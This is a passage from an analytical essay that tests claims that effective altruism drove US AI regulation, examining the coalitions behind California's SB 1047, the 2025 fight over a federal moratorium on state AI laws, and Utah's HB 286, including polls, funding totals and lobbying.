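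Ball offers a second explanation, which does not depend on effective altruism. He thinks California's legislators see themselves as America's technology regulators, and he quotes Wiener on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." Wiener made the same argument for SB 1047. Effective altruists have no particular interest in net neutrality, so he was evidently willing to regulate technology companies without their encouragement.

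Wiener fails the first three tests for a tie. He does not call himself an effective altruist in his statements about the bill, he did not argue from longtermism or any other belief distinctive to the movement, and Ball reports no payment to him. The fourth is doubtful, because a legislator and a bill's sponsor work closely together. On balance, he was an ally of effective altruists on this bill, and they influenced its contents, but he was not one of them. Ball could have accurately called the bill partly the work of a group funded by effective altruists, and that would have been enough for his purpose.

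### From alignment groups to unions

In the spring the bill's supporters looked a good deal like the list that Tan mocked. The Senate committee recorded 41 supporters in April and the Assembly committee 39 in June, which makes 44 different names. At least ten of them had clear ties to effective altruism, mostly through grants:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute
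- the research groups Redwood Research, FAR AI, Apart Research and Nonlinear
- the training programmes ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative
- the student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT.

Most of the others were small technology companies and investors. Ball describes the startups behind the bill as "often EA-aligned" but does not name them, so some of these are doubtful cases. Only two of the 44 were unions. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, told the Assembly committee they would support the bill if Wiener amended it.

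The coalition had changed a great deal by September. On the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed their main supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They named sixteen organisations, counting themselves, Anthropic, and a group that ran a petition for the bill. Two have clear ties to effective altruism, four are doubtful cases, and ten have no known tie.

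| Organisation | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Clear: money from Open Philanthropy, through its parent organisation |
| Anthropic | Clear: early staff, associates and investors |
| Encode Justice | Doubtful: close to safety groups, but founded by teenagers as a youth movement |
| Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion (technology companies) | Doubtful: they fall under Ball's general remark about startups, with no specific evidence |
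| Economic Security California Action | None known |
| SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions | None known |
| National Organization for Women, Parents Together, Latino Community Foundation and Accountable Tech | None known |

Anthropic was a hesitant supporter of the bill despite its tie to effective altruism. Dario Amodei said in June that the regulation was premature, and the company asked for amendments in July. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that he wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. If the movement had been directing the campaign for SB 1047, the AI company with the strongest ties to the movement would presumably have been easier to persuade.

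The text of SB 1047 also served aims other than safety, because Economic Security California Action helped shape the bill from the beginning. Alexander jokes that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy", and says that it came up with the idea for CalCompute and that someone made a deal to combine its wishes with those of the safety groups. The group also told senators that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed, and that the bill's rules on fair pricing would help those companies compete.

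The sponsors also listed more than 70 academic researchers, 120 employees of leading AI companies, 100 youth leaders and 180 artists. Some of them certainly had ties to effective altruism, but counting them would mean investigating several hundred people. Stuart Russell, one of the professors the sponsors offered to journalists, directs a centre at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy helped to start. The former OpenAI employees on the same list had worked on subjects such as alignment and interpretability, where effective altruists are common. Working on AI safety is not itself a tie, though, and people who know how a company tests its models have an obvious reason to hold an opinion about a bill on testing.

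Alexander calls the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who supported the bill, a long-time effective altruist. Gordon-Levitt is married to the former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley. An article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* summed up the debate over AI as "capitalism versus humanity", and Alexander says its writer is also an effective altruist. An opponent who suspected that the movement had supporters in Hollywood and on the left would have been right, though these two people are a small part of either group.

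### The poll showing 77% support

The sponsors also counted "77% of California voters" as members of their coalition. The figure comes from the *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), for which David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters in May. The firm did not name a client in its published summary, or say whether one had helped to write the question. Economic Security Project Action, one sponsor's national organisation, cited the result in September without saying who had paid for the poll.

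The question favoured the bill. Interviewers described a proposal to make companies test powerful AI systems for safety risks and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as "disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons". They did not mention cost, open models or companies leaving the state. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice used the same three examples, almost word for word, in a statement after the veto. This suggests the sponsors knew the question well, but it does not prove that they wrote it, because Gandhi could have copied the examples from the published summary.

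Other polls show how much the wording mattered, with each side getting roughly the answer it would have wanted. In a poll that opponents released in August, 28% of voters favoured the bill and 46% opposed it after being told it might drive companies and jobs out of California. Economic Security Project Action commissioned a national YouGov poll in September and reported 80% support in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

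For the most useful poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), whose founder had once organised effective altruist student groups, agreed on the question with an economist who opposed the bill. AIPI reports in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024) that it surveyed 1,018 likely voters in mid-September. Alexander gives the result as 62% in favour and 25% against. Because an opponent had approved the question, AIPI's ties to effective altruism matter less here. Probably somewhat over 60% of California's likely voters supported the bill once someone had explained it to them, which is less than 77% but still far more people than effective altruism has members.

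### Why unions and artists supported the bill

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, had been fighting over AI for more than a year. It made AI a central issue in its 2023 strike and won a rule requiring studios to get performers' consent, and pay them, before making digital replicas of them. It also championed two California bills on digital replicas, which Newsom signed in September 2024. A photograph published by SAG-AFTRA shows the union's president, Fran Drescher, beside him at the signing.

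The union drew on the same experience in its letter to Newsom about SB 1047. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* quotes its claim that "SAG-AFTRA knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses". The union's examples were fake pornography of its members and the theft of their likenesses, neither of which SB 1047 would have addressed. The union also mentioned the cyberattacks and biological weapons that the bill did cover, and called the bill "a measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public. It seems to have reasoned that companies that copied actors without asking could not be trusted to police themselves on anything more dangerous.

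SAG-AFTRA started from its members, as unions do, whereas an effective altruist would probably start from the number of lives at stake and ask where an hour of lobbying could do the most good. Alexander read the letter in a similar way. He thought it made the union sound opposed to AI copying voices and taking jobs, and willing to support almost any law against AI, however far it was from those concerns.

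The actors and other Hollywood figures who wrote separately to Newsom were more concerned with catastrophe. They included the director J.J. Abrams, the actor Mahershala Ali and the producer Shonda Rhimes, according to a report reproduced in the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. In their letter, quoted by The Verge, they thanked the governor for signing the replica bills but told him that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". This is an argument about AI safety, though it isn't specific to effective altruism.

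There is much less evidence of why the other four labor organisations supported the bill than there is for SAG-AFTRA. The sponsors listed SEIU, UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions without giving their reasons. Together they represent janitors, care workers, grocery workers and builders, so fear for jobs and distrust of technology companies are likely motives. But SB 1047 contained no protection against automation, and a union may also support an ally's bill in the hope that the ally will support its own.

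Women's groups gave fuller reasons for supporting the bill. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, told The Verge that she saw it as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable. She wrote to Newsom that the dangers experts warned about "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". That argument resembles the concerns of AI ethics researchers more than those of longtermists, although Nunes used it to support a safety bill. Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women, sounded more like a safety group when it warned that it would be too late for guardrails once someone had built the "first independent thinking AI". Both groups also compared AI with social media, which they thought legislators had regulated too late.

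The sponsors had designed their pitch for people like these. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI might wake up and kill everyone, because hackers or foreign states could use AI to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. The bill did cover those dangers, and the unions could read the text they were endorsing. Opponents could still fairly say that a group worried about extinction was promoting its bill by citing dangers the public would accept more readily.

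None of the unions has a known tie to effective altruism under any of the four tests. They do not describe themselves as effective altruists, and SAG-AFTRA argued from its members' interests rather than the movement's distinctive beliefs. No known grant from the movement's donors explains their support. The closest personal link is Gordon-Levitt, but his beliefs can't be attributed to a union of 160,000 people. Safety campaigners did help organise the support from Hollywood, as Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, but those members already had a grievance of their own.

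Tan, Ball and the From the New World essay did not call any union effective altruist. The label applied to the unions only by implication, when someone presented the whole bill as the movement's project. After the veto, in a passage that Alexander quotes, Ball complained that the actors "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI" and generally disliked technology, and that some of them supported SB 1047 while dismissing the possibility of catastrophe. He urged safety campaigners not to form an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders", which implies that he did not consider the unions effective altruists.

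People on the other side made the same distinction. Rob Wiblin, a host of the effective altruist podcast *80,000 Hours*, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a larger bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics researchers. Alexander admitted to many cultural and ethical differences with socialists but was willing to consider it. He thought the fight had shown the left that doomers would stand up to Silicon Valley billionaires, and that the left might now accept them as "allies of convenience".

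## 2025: Populist conservatives and the fight to keep state AI laws

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 blocked one state's bill, but in 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop all states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Much of their own party rebelled, and Republican governors, senators and broadcasters took the same side as the unions and safety campaigners who had backed Wiener. When David Sacks blamed effective altruists that November for Americans' distrust of AI, he did not account for these conservatives.

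### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state laws. A House committee approved it on 14 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, with few exceptions. Its supporters wanted to spare companies from following different rules in every state. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, nearly 100 state AI laws were then in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Sacks and another White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, also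 backed it.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it may not contain provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains how Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, got around this rule by rewriting the ban as a condition for states to receive $500 million in new federal broadband money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that his wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

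In late June, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents replied that any law written to restrain AI will burden it. They expected that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI copies of their voices, would not qualify for the exemption.

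Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. The margin overstates the Senate's support for state AI laws, since even Cruz voted for the amendment once he had lost.

### Who opposed it

Most of the moratorium's opponents signed public letters, so it is easy to see who they were:

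- Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June. They included Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Brian Kemp of Georgia and Spencer Cox of Utah.
- Forty state attorneys general called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, as Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* records.
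- The 260 state lawmakers who signed another letter were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.
- The progressive group Demand Progress gathered 141 organisations for a letter on 19 May. They included the service workers' union SEIU, the teachers' union AFT, National Nurses United, the American Federation of Musicians and many civil rights groups.
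- About 140 organisations, most of them concerned with child safety, wrote on 27 June. They ranged from the NAACP to conservative Christian groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council.

*Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* reports that the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined Blackburn in a letter of protest to the majority leader. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and members of the Freedom Caucus, the House's most conservative faction, also objected. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against the moratorium on his show, *War Room*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes opposition ranging from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left.

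The Demand Progress letter also brought together people who had quarrelled in 2023. Its signatories included Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR; Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047; and Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder had once organised effective altruist students. The signatories wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). They mostly discussed discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, and mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks only once.

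### The conservatives' reasons

The Republican Governors (2025) praised Trump's bill and his "vision of American AI dominance", but objected that Congress wanted to take away a power that belonged to the states without a proper public debate, which they called "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". They listed laws they stood to lose, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that companies must tell customers when they are talking to an AI. Sanders told Adams (2025), in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*, that "we simply cannot wait 10 years to ban abusive content like AI child pornography."

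State legislators made similar arguments. In Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had spent five years at Google, calls a decade "a lifetime in technology". Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who led the 260 lawmakers' letter, had a more personal reason to care about online safety. His teenage son killed himself in 2022 after a blackmailer targeted him on Instagram.

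Greene had voted for the House version of the bill and later admitted that she had not known it contained the moratorium. She declared herself "100% opposed" to the moratorium and refused to vote for the bill again unless the Senate took it out. She saw the moratorium as a violation of states' rights and thought it dangerous to restrict the states when nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

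Blackburn said that the provision could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Creators matter in her state, Tennessee, which has a large music industry, and many conservatives believe that technology companies censor them. She was willing, though, to let Congress override state laws once it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes the Democratic senator Ed Markey, who worked with her on the amendment, using similar language. He said that Congress would not "sell out our kids" to enrich "Big Tech billionaires".

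Hawley added arguments about religion and jobs in a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference. He said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Hawley, an evangelical Christian, thinks it denies the worth of ordinary people. He also told the conference that only humans should drive cars and trucks, which would protect millions of jobs.

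Bannon mixes the same concerns with a dislike of Silicon Valley's billionaires. He has complained that the government restricts nail salons more than it restricts the most dangerous technology in history. Joe Allen, the "transhumanism editor" of *War Room* since 2021, treats the merging of people with machines as both a spiritual and a political threat.

An effective altruist would have judged the moratorium mainly by how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe, and would have cared whether Congress or the states made the rules only if that changed the risk. Greene and the governors saw a state's right to govern itself as important in itself. The governors also wrote on behalf of their own citizens, whereas effective altruists try to give equal weight to people everywhere. Effective altruists care about abused children too, but they would first ask how neglected the problem was, and many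 established charities already work on it.

Bannon and Hawley come closest to the movement in their fear of what advanced AI could become. In October 2025 Bannon signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. In September Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, including tests for loss of human control. Both are AI safety proposals, but people can object to losing control of AI without believing in longtermism. Prince Harry and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed the superintelligence statement.

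### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks posted his accusation on X in early November 2025, shortly before the White House took up state laws again. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by effective altruist donors, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and "propaganda money". As evidence that the campaign had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

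For his account of the funding, Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. She has documented hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, the risk that it could destroy humanity. She traces much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum cryptocurrency network's creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried. She considers the movement "a top down one" rather than a grassroots one, which amounts to calling it astroturf, a campaign that looks spontaneous but is organised and paid for from above.

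Weiss-Blatt gives another reason for distrusting these groups in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. She argues that the movement's leaders cared most about AI from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. She quotes a user, whom she identifies as one of those leaders, telling a high-school student in 2011 that the movement's careers organisation was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". She also quotes MacAskill, who wrote a year later that existential risk "dwarfed" poverty for anyone who took the arguments seriously.

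These posts are good evidence that some leaders ranked AI above poverty early on and thought about how to present it. They are weaker evidence for her claim that the poverty work was a mirage, because for many years global health received more of the movement's money than AI safety did. Still, a reader might reasonably wonder whether a safety group that campaigns about children is telling the public what worries it most.

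### How Weiss-Blatt made the map and counted the money

Weiss-Blatt seems to have taken at least one version of her map from AI safety workers, who keep a public map of their field on AISafety.com. When *Map of AI Safety v2* announced a new version, a reader commented that *AI Panic* had used it the day before. Roytburg describes Weiss-Blatt's map as having hundreds of university labs, non-profits and blogs, which fits the AISafety.com map well.

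The AISafety.com map lists organisations that its maintainers consider a notable part of AI safety. They do not have to take money from effective altruists, want regulation or campaign. The map's 16 categories include blogs, podcasts, career support and even capabilities research, which is work to make AI more powerful. Anyone can suggest an addition, and closed projects remain in a "graveyard". The map is a useful directory of AI safety, but its number of entries is a poor measure of how many organisations lobby for AI laws.

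Weiss-Blatt counted the money separately. In December 2023, she explained an earlier total in Techdirt's *2023*, using grants that effective altruist funders had published on their websites and two public databases of donations. That total was half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out spending on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation.

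By late 2025 her total had passed $1 billion, which is believable. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million in AI safety donations from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and another $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, though some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other. So Sacks's figure was about right, and may have been low by the end of the year. But the figure covers everything these donors spent on AI risk, including technical research and training, and he described it as if it had all been spent on persuading the public.

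The donors also did not fund everyone on the map. Weiss-Blatt herself wrote in 2023 that nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's money had come from Elon Musk, who is not among the effective altruist donors she identified. But she put Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's funding at over 90%.

Very few of the moratorium's opponents are the kind of organisation the map covers. The table shows how many signatories work mainly on AI safety.

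| Letter against the moratorium | Signatories | AI safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, 19 May | 141 | 2 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode) |
| Child-safety groups, 27 June | About 140 | 1 (Encode) |
| Child-safety and consumer groups, 30 June | Over 130 | 3 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Future of Life Institute) |
| Republican governors, 27 June | 17 | 0 |
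| State attorneys general | 40 | 0 |
| State lawmakers | 260 | 0 |

The share is below 3% in each of the first three letters, but these percentages understate the safety campaigners' part in the fight. Encode is listed first on the child-safety letter of 27 June, and Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation were two of the four lead signatories three days later. Opponents could fairly say that AI safety groups helped to organise the coalition.

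AI safety donors also funded at least one signatory, the Center for Humane Technology, which became famous for criticising social media and signed both June letters. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, found that it had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". That grant is a good reason to look more closely at the Center, but not at the teachers' union or the anti-trafficking charities that also signed. Weiss-Blatt makes a similar distinction herself in an article about Stop AI, a small protest group in California, which she describes as volunteers without the funding that much of the movement has.

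### Did the money create the distrust?

Sacks needed more than a list of grants to show that donors had manufactured public opinion. The best evidence for his claim is probably the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made headlines around the world, and the Center got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The donors very likely helped make extinction from AI a topic of public debate.

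Most of their money had other purposes, though. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker lukeprog credits most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes, and calls public argument a small part of the work needed. He might play down a propaganda campaign if there were one, but people who want the movement to campaign more make the same observation as a complaint. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety work traditionally "excluded the public by design".

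People also dislike AI for reasons these donors did little to promote. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss" rather than what the billionaires talk about. He was defending his own movement and exaggerated a little, since most Americans in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But several of the common worries are subjects that Weiss-Blatt left out of her count because the grants were for something else.

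The comparison with China does not help Sacks much either. China's government controls the press and promotes AI, so Chinese optimism could be the opinion that needs explaining. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks himself said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that optimism about AI was much lower across Western countries. The figures came from a Stanford University report, which also put optimism at 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. American donors could have influenced opinion there too, but a shared cause, such as these countries' experience with social media, seems more likely. The same report found that American optimism had risen by four percentage points since 2022, while the donors were spending more than ever.

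Sacks was therefore right that a small group of donors had put roughly $1 billion into AI risk, but he had almost no evidence that their money had turned Americans against AI. He was still making the argument in April 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he blamed the Doomer Industrial Complex for consumers' negative feelings about AI. By then he had left the White House job and launched a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

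### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, when Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations, including unions, artists and parents' groups, signed a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Congress left the ban out of the bill.

Meanwhile, someone leaked a draft executive order that would have targeted state laws without going through Congress. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025) describes lawyers and policymakers going through every sentence of the draft and noticing how much power it gave Sacks. The institute, a conservative think tank, was not neutral, having signed both June letters. It also carried a report on the reaction further to the right, *The far right is mobilizing against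 Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025), which says the plan had stirred up pro-Trump podcasters who rarely criticised the president.

Trump signed a version of the order on 11 December. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules but to exempt child-safety laws, which addressed one of the conservatives' main objections.

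Many populist conservatives were still unhappy with the order. Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable" and accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's supporters against him while enriching themselves. Greene, who had already announced that she would leave Congress, wrote that "Federalism must be preserved". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that an executive order could not preempt a state legislature, and had earlier called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech. Blackburn was more accommodating, and a week after Trump signed the order she proposed a federal AI law that would override many state rules but protect children, creators, conservatives and local communities.

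Sacks does not appear to have called any of these people an effective altruist in 2025. Shortly before Trump signed the order, he posted a long defence of a single national rulebook and answered four concerns that conservatives had raised: child safety, local communities, creators and censorship. He treated these as real objections, as politicians usually do with allies. At the World Economic Forum he again chose a target on the left, criticising the socialist senator Bernie Sanders for wanting to halt the construction of data centres, although, as Bove notes, DeSantis had also called for limits on data centres the month before. Sacks warned there of "1,200 different AI laws in the states", a number that makes sense only if he was counting bills as well as laws.

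However, his theory that propaganda explains why Americans distrust AI implied that conservatives who distrust it had fallen for the propaganda too. Weiss-Blatt suggests how this might have happened, writing that AI safety groups test which messages work on voters of each party. Political campaigns do this all the time, and a tested message may well have reached some Republican voters. But this poorly explains the views of Bannon, whose show was attacking transhumanism before ChatGPT existed, or of governors defending laws that their own legislatures had passed.

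### Do populist conservatives have ties to effective altruism?

Bannon, Hawley, Blackburn and Greene do not call themselves effective altruists. Their beliefs are also far from the movement's, most clearly on foreign aid. In July 2025, a few weeks after the moratorium failed, Hawley, Blackburn and Greene all voted to cancel about $8 billion of it. Bannon has spent a decade arguing for "America First". Hawley's attack on transhumanism puts him close to Gebru and Torres, who treat transhumanism and effective altruism as parts of one bundle.

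There is also no known funding from the movement's donors behind the positions the four took in 2025. The only connection found is through staff and associates. Hawley has worked on AI bills with Blumenthal since 2023, when they jointly proposed licences for AI developers and Blumenthal's office had a fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy. The movement may have influenced Hawley's bills through this fellow, but a fellow in a colleague's office is too distant a connection to count as a tie.

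Bannon's signature on the Future of Life Institute's statement shows that he agreed with a group that has ties to the effective altruism movement, just as his later appearance with Sanders, in September 2026, shows that he agreed with the left. The governors and attorneys general also have no known ties to the movement, though nobody has checked the staff of their 57 offices. A few conservatives probably do have ties, since the movement has a small right-wing minority, but none of them is known to have led the Republican revolt against the moratorium.

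## Early 2026: Child-safety bills and conservative activists

In 2025 Sacks blamed effective altruists for Americans' distrust of AI but avoided calling his conservative opponents effective altruists. Early in 2026 a conservative newsletter claimed that effective altruists were recruiting Republicans and parents as cover, which offered a way to blame the movement for conservative opposition without calling the conservatives members of it. Sacks shared one of the newsletter's articles. Its main examples were HB 286, a Utah bill that a Republican sponsored and bereaved parents supported, and Humans First, a campaign group whose staff included prominent Trump supporters. Organisations with real ties to effective altruism had helped both, so the dispute was over whether those organisations were in charge.

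### What HB 286 required

Doug Fiefia, the Utah state representative and former Google employee who had spoken against the moratorium, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill's text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), separated two kinds of danger. One was catastrophic risk, which meant a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Companies would have had to publish a safety plan for such risks and follow it.

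A company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. The plan would have had to address the risk of the chatbot treating a child in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, self-harm or severe distress.

Both plans would have applied only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. These companies would have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and to the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines would have run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it did not forbid a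 company to release a dangerous model. Its rules on catastrophic risk closely followed SB 53, the California law that Wiener wrote after Newsom's veto, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the child protection plan.

### How the bill died

A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January. On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". According to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source told Axios that the officials had not suggested any changes that would make it acceptable.

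The memo gave no reasons, but Utah Republicans offered some. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). State Senator Daniel McCay told the Associated Press that the bill went beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" (Riccardi, 2026, *Trump Wants To Stop States From Regulating AI*).

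HB 286 never reached a floor vote. The dated history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that it never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate. House members postponed debate on 5 February, a week before the memo, and shelved the bill on 6 March. The White House may still have caused the delay, because its officials were probably talking to Fiefia by early February.

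A White House official told Axios that the administration "fully supports child safety". The progress of Fiefia's other AI bill that session partly supports this claim. The bill would have required companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a person. The House passed it while HB 286 was stalled there, so the rules for frontier developers were probably the main obstacle to HB 286. The defeat did not visibly hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he challenged McCay for his Senate seat and won the primary with 69.5% of the vote.

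### Did $10,000 buy the bill?

On 14 January Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000. HB 286 became public five days later. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* first reported the gift. The article is about progressive influence and does not mention effective altruism. Its evidence against Encode includes that some staff had worked for Democrats and some list pronouns on LinkedIn.

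The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* used many of the same facts and also named effective altruism. It described "a textbook influence operation" by a network whose staff had been "connected to the Effective Altruism (EA) movement", and said the gift's timing was no coincidence.

No one seems to dispute that the gift was made. Encode did not deny it in the replies the Examiner printed, and Fiefia did not respond to the paper. Neither article gives his total fundraising, which would show how much $10,000 mattered to him.

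The timing is poor evidence that the money bought the bill. Fiefia can hardly have started drafting such a detailed bill in the five days after the gift. A second organisation, the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for laws against severe harm from AI, also had an analyst registered as a Utah lobbyist in October 2025, three months earlier. If the two groups persuaded Fiefia to sponsor HB 286, they almost certainly did so before Encode donated. Encode was more likely supporting a legislator who already agreed with it, as donors often do.

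Their lobbying is better evidence of influence. The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, and helped Encode commission a favourable poll, which Encode then used in a mass-texting campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* found similar lobbying in Nebraska, where a Republican introduced a bill on AI safety plans days after both groups had registered lobbyists. The two groups were evidently running a campaign across several states, as trade associations and other lobby groups do, and a Utah legislator could reasonably want to know who was behind it.

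The two groups openly supported the bill. Fiefia's announcement, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, quotes staff from both and credits "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups." It does not mention the gift or explain where the Secure AI Project's leaders had come from.

The Secure AI Project is clearly tied to effective altruism through its staff. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and Howie Lempel, whom the Examiner calls its policy director, spent about a year there.

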